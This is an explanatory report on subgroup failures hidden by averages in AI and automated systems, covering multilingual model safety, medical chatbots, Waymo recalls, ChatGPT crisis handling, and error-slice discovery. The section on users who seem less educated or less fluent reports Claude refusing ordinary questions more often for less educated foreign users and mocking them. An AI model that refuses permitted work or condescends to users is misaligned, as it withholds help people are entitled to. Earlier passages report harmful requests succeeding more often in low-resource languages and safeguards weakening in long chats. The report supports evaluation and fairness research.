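The gap between English and the low-resource languages was 1.81 points in the small model and 0.79 in the large one. The small model did noticeably worse even in German, which has plenty of training data. Companies often choose small models because they are cheap to run, so a test of a developer's largest model may be a poor guide to the one people use.

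Across seven open models, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded in low-resource languages also varied widely, from 1.2% to 37.2%. Some developers have evidently made their models much safer in these languages than others have.

### When the grader is also a language model

A language model used to judge another model's answers may be less reliable in the languages testers are worried about. Vij and colleagues found that an automatic judge and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on 5% of answers or less.

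The judge and the human reviewers disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge accepted many such answers that the reviewers rejected. An audit that relied on the judge alone would have overstated the models' safety, and by different amounts in different languages.

A faulty judge can also exaggerate a gap. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared how often models refused the same prompts in ten African languages and in English. According to an existing automatic judge, models refused few of the harmful prompts in most of the African languages and more in English. Refusal rates were sometimes higher in Amharic and Swahili. The study's new judge found higher refusal rates in the African languages. *AfriGuard* suggests this may be partly because the new judge could read longer texts, while the older one cut some of them off. Part of the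 apparent gap may therefore have come from the older judge rather than the models.

To correct this kind of error with Kawano and colleagues' method, testers need enough human grades in every language, not just English.

### Medical questions in nine languages

A medical chatbot can fail people by refusing to answer as well as by giving a wrong answer. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, collecting 400 responses per language from each model. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined to answer and gave no useful information.

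| Model | Refusals, all languages |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| o4-mini | 0.03% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.00% |

GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu (eight refusals) and 1.5% in Swahili (six). Together, these two languages accounted for 14 of the roughly 16 refusals across all nine languages. Someone who saw only the overall rate of 0.44% would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

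The gap had almost disappeared in the newer GPT-5.4, which refused about two of 3,600 questions, so few that the remaining differences between languages could easily be chance. The researchers also point out that refusals may reflect a company's policies as well as a model's abilities. A model that never refuses isn't necessarily safe either, because it may still give wrong answers more often in some languages, and counting refusals doesn't measure that.

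Auditors of medical image programs often face a more basic obstacle because nobody has recorded the trait they need. Buolamwini and Gebru give the example of a 2017 program that detected melanoma from photographs as accurately as experts. Auditors can't measure such a program's accuracy for different skin types without images labelled by skin colour and other skin features. Labels aren't enough if the groups are small, as in the study of heart scans mentioned earlier.

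### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

A chatbot can give two people different answers to the same question in the same language if it has information about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. They placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions from two standard sets, one on science and one on common misconceptions. Because the questions stayed the same, any consistent change in the answers had to come from the biography.

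In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country but were otherwise as similar as possible, including in language and hobbies. The table shows the share of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly. A refusal counted as a failure.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
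| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian, but by only four for the less educated American and less than one for the educated Iranian. As with the face programs, the harm was concentrated where two traits were combined. GPT-4's results barely changed.

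Llama's fall from 88.7% to 66.0% isn't good evidence of a bias against less educated people. Its accuracy fell with every biography, and was almost as low for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Any extra text about the user seems to have made this small model less accurate. On the questions about misconceptions, though, Llama did slightly better with these biographies than without them.

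Refusals showed a similar pattern. In the main experiments, Claude refused 3.6% of questions with no biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners, but 10.9% for less educated foreigners. The average across the four groups was about 5%, which hides the clearly higher rate for one of them. Claude sometimes declined to discuss nuclear power, drugs or women's health with less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions for other users. GPT-4 almost never refused questions from any group.

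The researchers also read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those addressed to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those addressed to educated users. In some answers, Claude imitated broken English. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not have shown this.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the biography. In a separate experiment with different biographies, Claude answered about 80% of the science questions correctly for less educated Iranians, compared with 69% in the table. GPT-4, which had shown no effect in the first experiment, dropped from 96% to about 94% for less educated users of every nationality. The study used only a few biographies per group, so it shows that these models sometimes treated users differently but doesn't reliably measure the effect for less educated or foreign users in general.

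GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024. Their makers have since replaced all three, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. The risk remains relevant because chatbots can now remember details about a user between conversations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that a model could learn the kind of information in their biographies through ChatGPT's memory feature.

### Invented users

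Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their schooling. In the study, the less educated foreign user was Alexei, a man from a small Russian village who fishes, repairs old cars and writes in broken English. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that models tend to produce caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. They tested only questions in English.

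Some testers have a language model play the user. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) explains why this works poorly for people with low literacy. A model told to act as someone who can't read a chart doesn't have that difficulty itself, so it produces the kind of text that usually accompanies descriptions of such people. It has few real examples to imitate, because people who struggle with charts seldom write about the experience. Changing the description from "difficulty reading charts" to "a third-grade reading level" can also produce quite different responses, even if the tester meant the same kind of person.

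*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared how simulated and real Bangladeshis answered questions about their culture. The simulated people did far worse with every model tested. A tester who used simulated people to check a chatbot for Bangladesh might overlook mistakes that a real user would notice at once.

Simulated users are still useful for finding possible problems quickly, since a tester can change one detail and run thousands of questions overnight. But measuring how often people get worse answers requires data from real users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest recruiting volunteers, or comparing the quality of answers across different groups of users in existing collections of conversations.

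## Failures of AI systems in use

Once a system is in use, its operator can collect records of real people in situations that no tester planned. Driverless cars have some of the best such records, because US regulators require companies to report crashes, and the results can be compared with those of human drivers. The largest set comes from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

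### How Waymo calculates the 82%

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance Waymo's cars drove, they had about 180 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. The Waymo count comes from reports the company must file with NHTSA and includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault.

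Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the miles driven by both vehicles are in the total. It raises the injury rate by nearly half because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Finally, it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

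The reduction would be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes, or about 73% without San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected from human drivers. Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar across cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

The benefit remains after these checks. Crashes in which any vehicle's air bag went off also fell by 82%, and that comparison uses no correction for unreported crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides independent support. IIHS researchers counted only the crashes in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury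 crashes.

The two analyses differ more in their results for individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of 35%, while Waymo found one of 90%, its largest in any city. They counted different crashes over different years, and Waymo's weighting towards busier districts may explain part of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

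The comparison group is all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so the 82% doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also doesn't publish a separate result for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for that result to be statistically reliable. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, described earlier, required 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo had driven.

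### People outside the car

Waymo also breaks its injury crashes down by type. The table shows the main ones.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

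The reduction in crashes was at least as large for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as the overall average, although an average over mostly car-to-car crashes might have hidden worse results for these groups. The small counts leave some uncertainty. There were only eight motorcycle crashes, so by chance alone the true reduction could be anywhere from about 63% to 92%. The weakest result is for front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

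The table doesn't separate child pedestrians from adults. One of Waymo's cars hit a student near an elementary school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The student had crossed quickly from between two stopped vehicles, and the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when it braked. She walked to the kerb on her own. One case isn't enough to tell whether the cars protect children as well as they protect adults.

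### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too soon. The company explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

Waymo programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known problems around school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move to clear the road.

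Waymo says it checks every release against safety criteria before putting it on the road, but it did not catch this fault. The company's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, a few days after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

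NHTSA had opened its own investigation on October 17 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By early December, Texas officials had counted 19 illegal school bus passes since the start of the school year. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the Austin school district reported five in November and another on December 1, two weeks after the last car had received the update.

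When Waymo announced the recall, it defended its overall record by saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). This figure, which may well have been accurate, was not evidence of how the cars behaved around school buses. Nobody had been hit, so none of the 19 passes counted as a crash, and the fault did not affect the figure.

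If each of the 19 passes had injured a child, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%, but the reduction for pedestrians would have fallen from 93% to about 72%.

The updated software didn't end the problem, partly because software was not the only cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a query to a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A test of the driving software alone would not have caught the assistant's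 mistake.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo reviewed how often they do before deciding on the recall. But the recall report gives no violation rate for human drivers or for Waymo's cars. Without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met, outsiders can't tell whether the cars did better or worse than the drivers around them. The NTSB is also looking into a pass on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

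### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones, and a recall and a software fix did not stop the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first part of this history. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

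Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. It began returning to freeways on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. That makes at least 24 since April. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the last eleven.

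California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A department spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into active work zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Three cars had entered a closure on US Route 101 on November 5, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the department had considered the restrictions and fixes that followed incidents in May.

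Waymo then stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In late November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes. The only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software.

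The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so no one could have used it to foresee the freeway incidents. Waymo leaves freeways out because it has driven too few miles on them for a reliable comparison. The reason is statistically sound, but it means the published safety record didn't cover the roads the cars had started using most recently, where they had a serious fault.

The incidents also came in clusters, because every car runs nearly the same software. When one Waymo car misreads a row of cones, other Waymo cars on the same road are likely to make the same mistake, as seven did in May. A human driver would probably read the cones correctly even if the driver ahead had not. A low average error rate is therefore less reassuring for a fleet than for the same number of independent drivers.

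### Rare people and rare situations

Waymo's records show how groups such as pedestrians and motorcyclists fared, but dividing the crash records by who was hurt would not have revealed the problem with stopped school buses and closed lanes. These are situations, and most people who share the road with a Waymo car never meet it in either one. The relevant figure is how often the cars fail each time the situation arises, which Waymo has not published for buses or closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar recall in May 2026, of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

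Some situations put one group at particular risk. Children are the most likely to step out from behind a school bus, and construction workers are the people standing in a closed lane. A tester who broke results down only by group might have found that both were safe on average, because most of their encounters with Waymo cars happen in other situations.

Waymo's cars very probably prevented hundreds of injuries on city streets, even though they also drove past buses loading children and into lanes where people were working. California's response reflected both facts, banning the cars from freeways but letting them keep operating on other streets.

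### Chatbot users in crisis

An average over a chatbot's users can cover even more people, so it can hide failures that affect many of them. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users may be in a mental health crisis. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these groups included about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, though some people may be in both.

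Signs of suicidal thoughts, including indirect ones, appeared in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. A tester who drew 10,000 messages at random would expect to find five. If ChatGPT had answered every such message badly and everything else perfectly, its overall success rate would still have been 99.95%.

OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change these estimates considerably. If the system for detecting these conversations wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, equal to two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The system could also miss people who describe their distress indirectly.

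OpenAI used three methods to measure how an update to GPT-5, then its main model, changed the answers these users got. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted answers as judged by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | 52% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Acceptable answers in an automatic test, before and after the update | 77% and 91% | 27% and 92% |
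| Estimated unwanted answers in actual use, compared with before the update | 65% fewer | 65% fewer |

The automatic test consisted of deliberately difficult conversations, so its scores don't apply to typical ones. Still, the version of GPT-5 that people had been using gave an acceptable answer in only 27% of the test conversations about psychosis and similar conditions. OpenAI didn't publish that score until it had a better model to compare it with.

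All three methods point to an improvement, but its practical effect is unclear. OpenAI didn't publish the number of bad answers before the 65% reduction, so readers can't calculate how many remain. OpenAI also wrote the standard for a good answer, with advice from clinicians, and the clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Most importantly, all three methods measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether users got help or came to harm. The scores describe 2025 models that OpenAI has since replaced.

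Use also revealed that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew long, which OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that broke its safety rules many messages later. A test made up of single questions can't detect this failure.

### A health score that predicted cost

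The best-known failure of this kind involved a much simpler system, the algorithm mentioned earlier that used patients' health costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. American hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

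Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so by that measure the algorithm treated the groups alike. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

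The algorithm predicted cost accurately, but cost was a poor measure of patients' need for care. The researchers could show this because the hospital also held diagnoses and test results, which provided a second measure of need. Working with the algorithm's maker, they found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

In the month the study came out, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm. In a 2021 guide, Obermeyer and other researchers told organisations to start by comparing what an algorithm should predict with what it actually predicts. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring federally funded health-care organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The algorithm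 in the study did not use race, so a search for tools that do would not have found it.

### Who is missing from the records

Field records can quickly show that a failure happens to real people, and roughly how often. Waymo's engineers traced the school bus fault within about six weeks of the first known case because they could replay each event in detail. As with the air bag deaths of the 1990s, a few well-documented cases were enough to justify a change before anyone could calculate a rate.

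Incident counts alone are not enough to compare systems or groups of people, because they depend on how much people use a system, where they use it and who records what goes wrong. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against treating reports that companies file for regulators as if they were designed for comparison. NHTSA requires driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily and others do not, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

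The operator usually has the best data but also an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't dismiss a company's own analysis for this reason, since outsiders often can't do one without the company's data. They call for openness about methods and for independent replication where possible. Waymo does fairly well on both, because it publishes the crash lists and mileage behind its figures and IIHS has reached a similar result for injuries.

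Even good records can leave out details needed to study particular groups. The federal crash reports give the worst injury in each crash but not how many people were hurt that badly. For part of 2025, the reporting form also had no zip code field, which made it harder to compare neighbourhoods.

Other failures go unrecorded because nobody can notice them. The Austin bus in the January case had stop-arm cameras, which film vehicles that pass illegally. A district without them could have the same problem and far less evidence of it, so the number of reports from Austin doesn't show that Waymo's cars behaved worse there than elsewhere.

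People who use a system less also contribute less evidence about it. Waymo's cars go mostly where customers want rides, so there is less data from neighbourhoods where few people order them. The cities in Waymo's analysis get little snow, so its results can't be used to predict how the cars would perform in snow. If a chatbot serves speakers of one language badly, many of them may stop using it, and their share of complaints could fall as a result.

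Obermeyer and colleagues found the same distortion in medical spending, where patients who received less care appeared to need less of it. They could correct for this only among the hospital's existing patients, because people who had never managed to see a doctor there had no score.

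## Choosing which groups to test

A system's records contain no failures for people it never served, so testers have to decide which groups to look for. Crash laboratories choose from a handful of dummies, but AI testers can define groups by any trait of the user, the question or the situation, which creates far more groups than anyone could test. Testers narrow them down in six main ways, each of which finds some failures and misses others.

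### Where the groups come from

An obvious starting point is the traits that discrimination law protects, such as sex, race, age and disability. They suit a test for discrimination, and outsiders can compare systems if every developer uses the same list. But the trait may have little to do with why a system fails. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when programs that read chest X-rays perform differently for women and men, the cause is often not sex but another factor, such as the tubes and lines attached to very ill patients. Many developers don't report even the standard traits. The paper cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups.

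A tester can also choose whichever groups have enough cases in the existing data. This takes little effort and gives precise results, but a group's size in the data doesn't measure its risk. With a minimum of 100 people per group, a test using the older face dataset IJB-A would have left out darker-skinned women, because the dataset contained only about 22 of them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical imaging, similarly notes that recorded traits don't always match the ways programs fail patients.

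If a trait varies along a scale, as age and body size do, testers can choose people at the extremes, such as the small woman represented by the 5th percentile dummy. This covers a wide range with few tests, but it may miss dangers to people in the middle, which is the concern in the dispute over female dummies. Testers can't use this method for traits without a scale.

Another approach is to ask how the system might fail and who would be exposed. Closeness to the air bag explained air bag deaths in the 1990s better than sex or height did. Radiologists know that a heart looks larger when the X-ray beam enters through the chest instead of the back, so someone testing a program that detects enlarged hearts would separate the two kinds of image. In Bissoto's data, a program detected 59% of enlarged hearts when the beam entered through the back and 46% when it entered through the chest. This approach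 misses failures whose mechanism nobody has thought of.

The people affected can often name a group that developers overlooked. For example, the Austin school district kept reporting Waymo cars that passed its buses after the company had updated the software. But some people have no organisation to speak for them, and others, such as patients whose scans a program misread, can't tell that a system has failed them.

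Finally, a tester can start from the errors and look for what they have in common. This requires no theory about who is at risk, so it can reveal groups nobody had considered, but it can also produce meaningless ones.

### A collapsed lung with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how a model can score well on a diagnosis overall but fail on one form of it. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different and carry different risks. If nobody has labelled the subtypes, the score for the whole diagnosis mainly reflects the most common one. The researchers called this problem hidden stratification.

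Their most worrying example was a program that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 for those without one. The program did better on patients doctors had already treated and worse on untreated patients, whose lives could depend on the diagnosis. The overall score was still fairly high because 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had drains.

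Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subtypes. One is for an expert to list the subtypes in advance and label the test images by subtype. A radiologist did this for a program that detected 98.1% of hip fractures and found that it detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The method is slow, and it misses any subtype the expert leaves off the list.

Experts can also look through the program's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist who did this noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the program missed had no chest drain. This method takes less labelling, but a person can easily overlook a rare subtype that accounts for only a few of the mistakes.

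The researchers also grouped the images by similarity using k-means, a standard clustering method, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so anyone looking at the two would probably have noticed the difference. On a second data set, of bones and joints, the clusters barely differed in the subtypes that mattered.

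### How slice discovery works

Researchers have since built many tools that automatically search for failing groups, which they call error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a set of cases whose average error exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin and that are similar enough for a person to interpret the set. Without the second condition, any collection of errors would qualify.

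Bissoto and colleagues applied a simplified version of a well-known tool, Domino, to the program for enlarged hearts. It works as follows:

1. A general image model turns each X-ray into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images.
2. The tester shortens the lists, keeping the combinations of numbers that vary most, and adds the tested program's prediction for each image.
3. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar numbers and similar predictions. A setting controls how much the predictions count.
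4. The tester sorts a fresh set of images into the same groups and calculates the program's scores for each group.
5. The tester looks for what the images in each low-scoring group share.

The original Domino also uses the correct answers in the third step, so that errors of the same kind tend to end up together. In the last step, it compares each group with a set of phrases and picks the closest one, according to *CASPER* (2026). *CASPER* also describes SliceTeller, which searches through combinations of recorded traits instead of clustering images. This search can return a very large number of combinations, so SliceTeller has to discard redundant ones.

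Bissoto and colleagues searched 22,281 test images for groups and found 15, with accuracy ranging from 61% to 92%. When they divided the same images by recorded traits, such as age and other illnesses, accuracy ranged only from 80% to 94%. They concluded that searching for groups exposes larger gaps than the usual breakdown by recorded traits.

Much of the difference comes from one group, which is roughly the set of images the program called positive rather than a real group of patients, because the clustering used the program's predictions. In this group, 61% of patients had enlarged hearts, so the program's accuracy was 61%. Without it, accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%, only slightly wider than the range for recorded traits. Putting the positive predictions in their own group also makes the program look worse at detecting enlarged hearts in the other groups, because a larger share of the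 enlarged hearts left there are ones it missed.

Some of the other groups were more informative. Pacemakers were common in the second-worst group, which suggested that they caused some of the program's errors. The researchers retrained the program to do better on that group, and its accuracy on images with known pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were only 200 such images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

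The groups found also depend on the image model used to find them. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the general image model with one trained on medical material, they found a group of older patients and several groups with lung disease, but no longer found one of heavier men. Some groups in both searches had no explanation in the records, although the data set was unusually rich. A doctor would have to look at the images to find out what each of these groups had in common, if anything.

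A search for groups with high failure rates can miss them if the data it uses leaves out the cause of the failures. Developers train image programs to ignore differences in sharpness or noise, so clustering images by a program's internal numbers may miss failures that such differences cause. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) instead grouped X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail. A program's scores varied more across these groups than across random groups with the same sizes and the same share of sick patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. For language models, the wording of a question may be a poor guide to which group it belongs in. *FailureScope* (2026) compared 18 models on 1,253 hard tasks and found that tasks formed clearer groups when sorted by which models failed them than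 by topic.

### How often the tools find real groups

Nobody has a complete list of the groups a real system fails on, and *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard test for tools that look for them. Researchers therefore test these tools on data sets with some known failing groups. In one data set, most photographs of land birds have land in the background and most photographs of water birds have water. A program trained on these photographs partly learns to recognise the background, so it does badly on land birds over water and water birds over land.

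In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several tools on four such data sets, each with two known failing groups. For each group a tool found, they took the ten images that fit it best and counted how many came from a known failing group. The table shows the average for the best matches, using ordinary image programs.

| Tool | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Handwritten digits |
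| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 53% | 61% | 75% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 34% | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| k-means | 5% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Even with the best tools, only about half to three-quarters of the first ten images in each group were the right ones, and the share was usually lower in the rest of the group. On the bird photographs, only 5% of the images in Domino's matching groups belonged to the known failing groups, so a tester who looked beyond the first ten would have seen mostly other images.

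The researchers' own tool scored between 78% and 100%. But it works only on programs that first identify named features, such as the colour of a wing, and then base their answer on them. It therefore needs labels for the features, which few real data sets have.

Results for language models are also mixed. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, began with topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time, then checked whether four methods could rediscover them from the individual errors. A score of 5 meant a perfect description of the topic, and a 3 meant a partial one that often left out something important. The simplest method, giving all the wrong answers to GPT-4o and asking what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 across seven tests. An earlier clustering method never scored above 3.25. The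 scores didn't penalise a method for listing patterns that weren't there. GPT-4o is now old, so a current model might do better.

A tester should therefore treat the output of these tools as leads to investigate. An empty result is weak evidence of safety, because the tools often missed groups known to exist. The number of groups found isn't a count of separate faults. *HiBug2* reports that fixing one slice also improved the program's performance on overlapping slices.

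### Fair by sex and fair by race

Testing one trait at a time can miss a failing group even if the tester has chosen the right traits. Suppose a system handles 1,000 people and fails 100 of them.

| | Women | Men | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 18 of 100 (18%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| White | 32 of 400 (8%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

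Suppose a system has a 10% failure rate for women, for men, for Black people and for white people, but fails Black women nine times as often as Black men. Separate reports by sex and by race would show no gap. By contrast, the face program from Face++ had visible gaps by sex and by skin tone, which might have prompted someone to look further.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen by accident, because training a system to equalise results by sex and by race does not train it to equalise them for Black women. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Kearns and colleagues later found that common methods for making systems fairer often left large gaps for groups defined by a combination of traits.

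The remedy is to test combinations of traits, but 18 yes-or-no traits produce 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues showed that the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of traits if the tester wants an average over the whole population for each combination. The difficulty is computing time, because they also proved that finding the worst-treated group among many can be impractically slow. In practice, ordinary machine learning methods can often find it, and the researchers used them successfully on a crime data set with 18 protected traits.

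### Accurate predictions for overlapping groups

Multicalibration is a way to protect many groups at once in systems that predict probabilities. A risk score is calibrated if, among patients with a score of 30%, about 30% have the predicted outcome. If 1,000 patients have that score and 300 return to hospital, the score is calibrated overall. But if 500 of those patients are over 70 and 200 of those 500 return, the score should have been 40% for the older patients and 20% for the younger ones.

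In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) required the score to be calibrated, to within a small error, in every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap and can include any that a simple rule can identify from the data, such as women over 70 who attend a particular clinic. The training method looks for a group and a score level where the predictions are off by more than the allowed error, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more such errors. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true rates, so the method loses almost no overall accuracy.

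The guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that the number of cases their method needs is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where α is the allowed error and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure. Halving the minimum group size multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by about 45.

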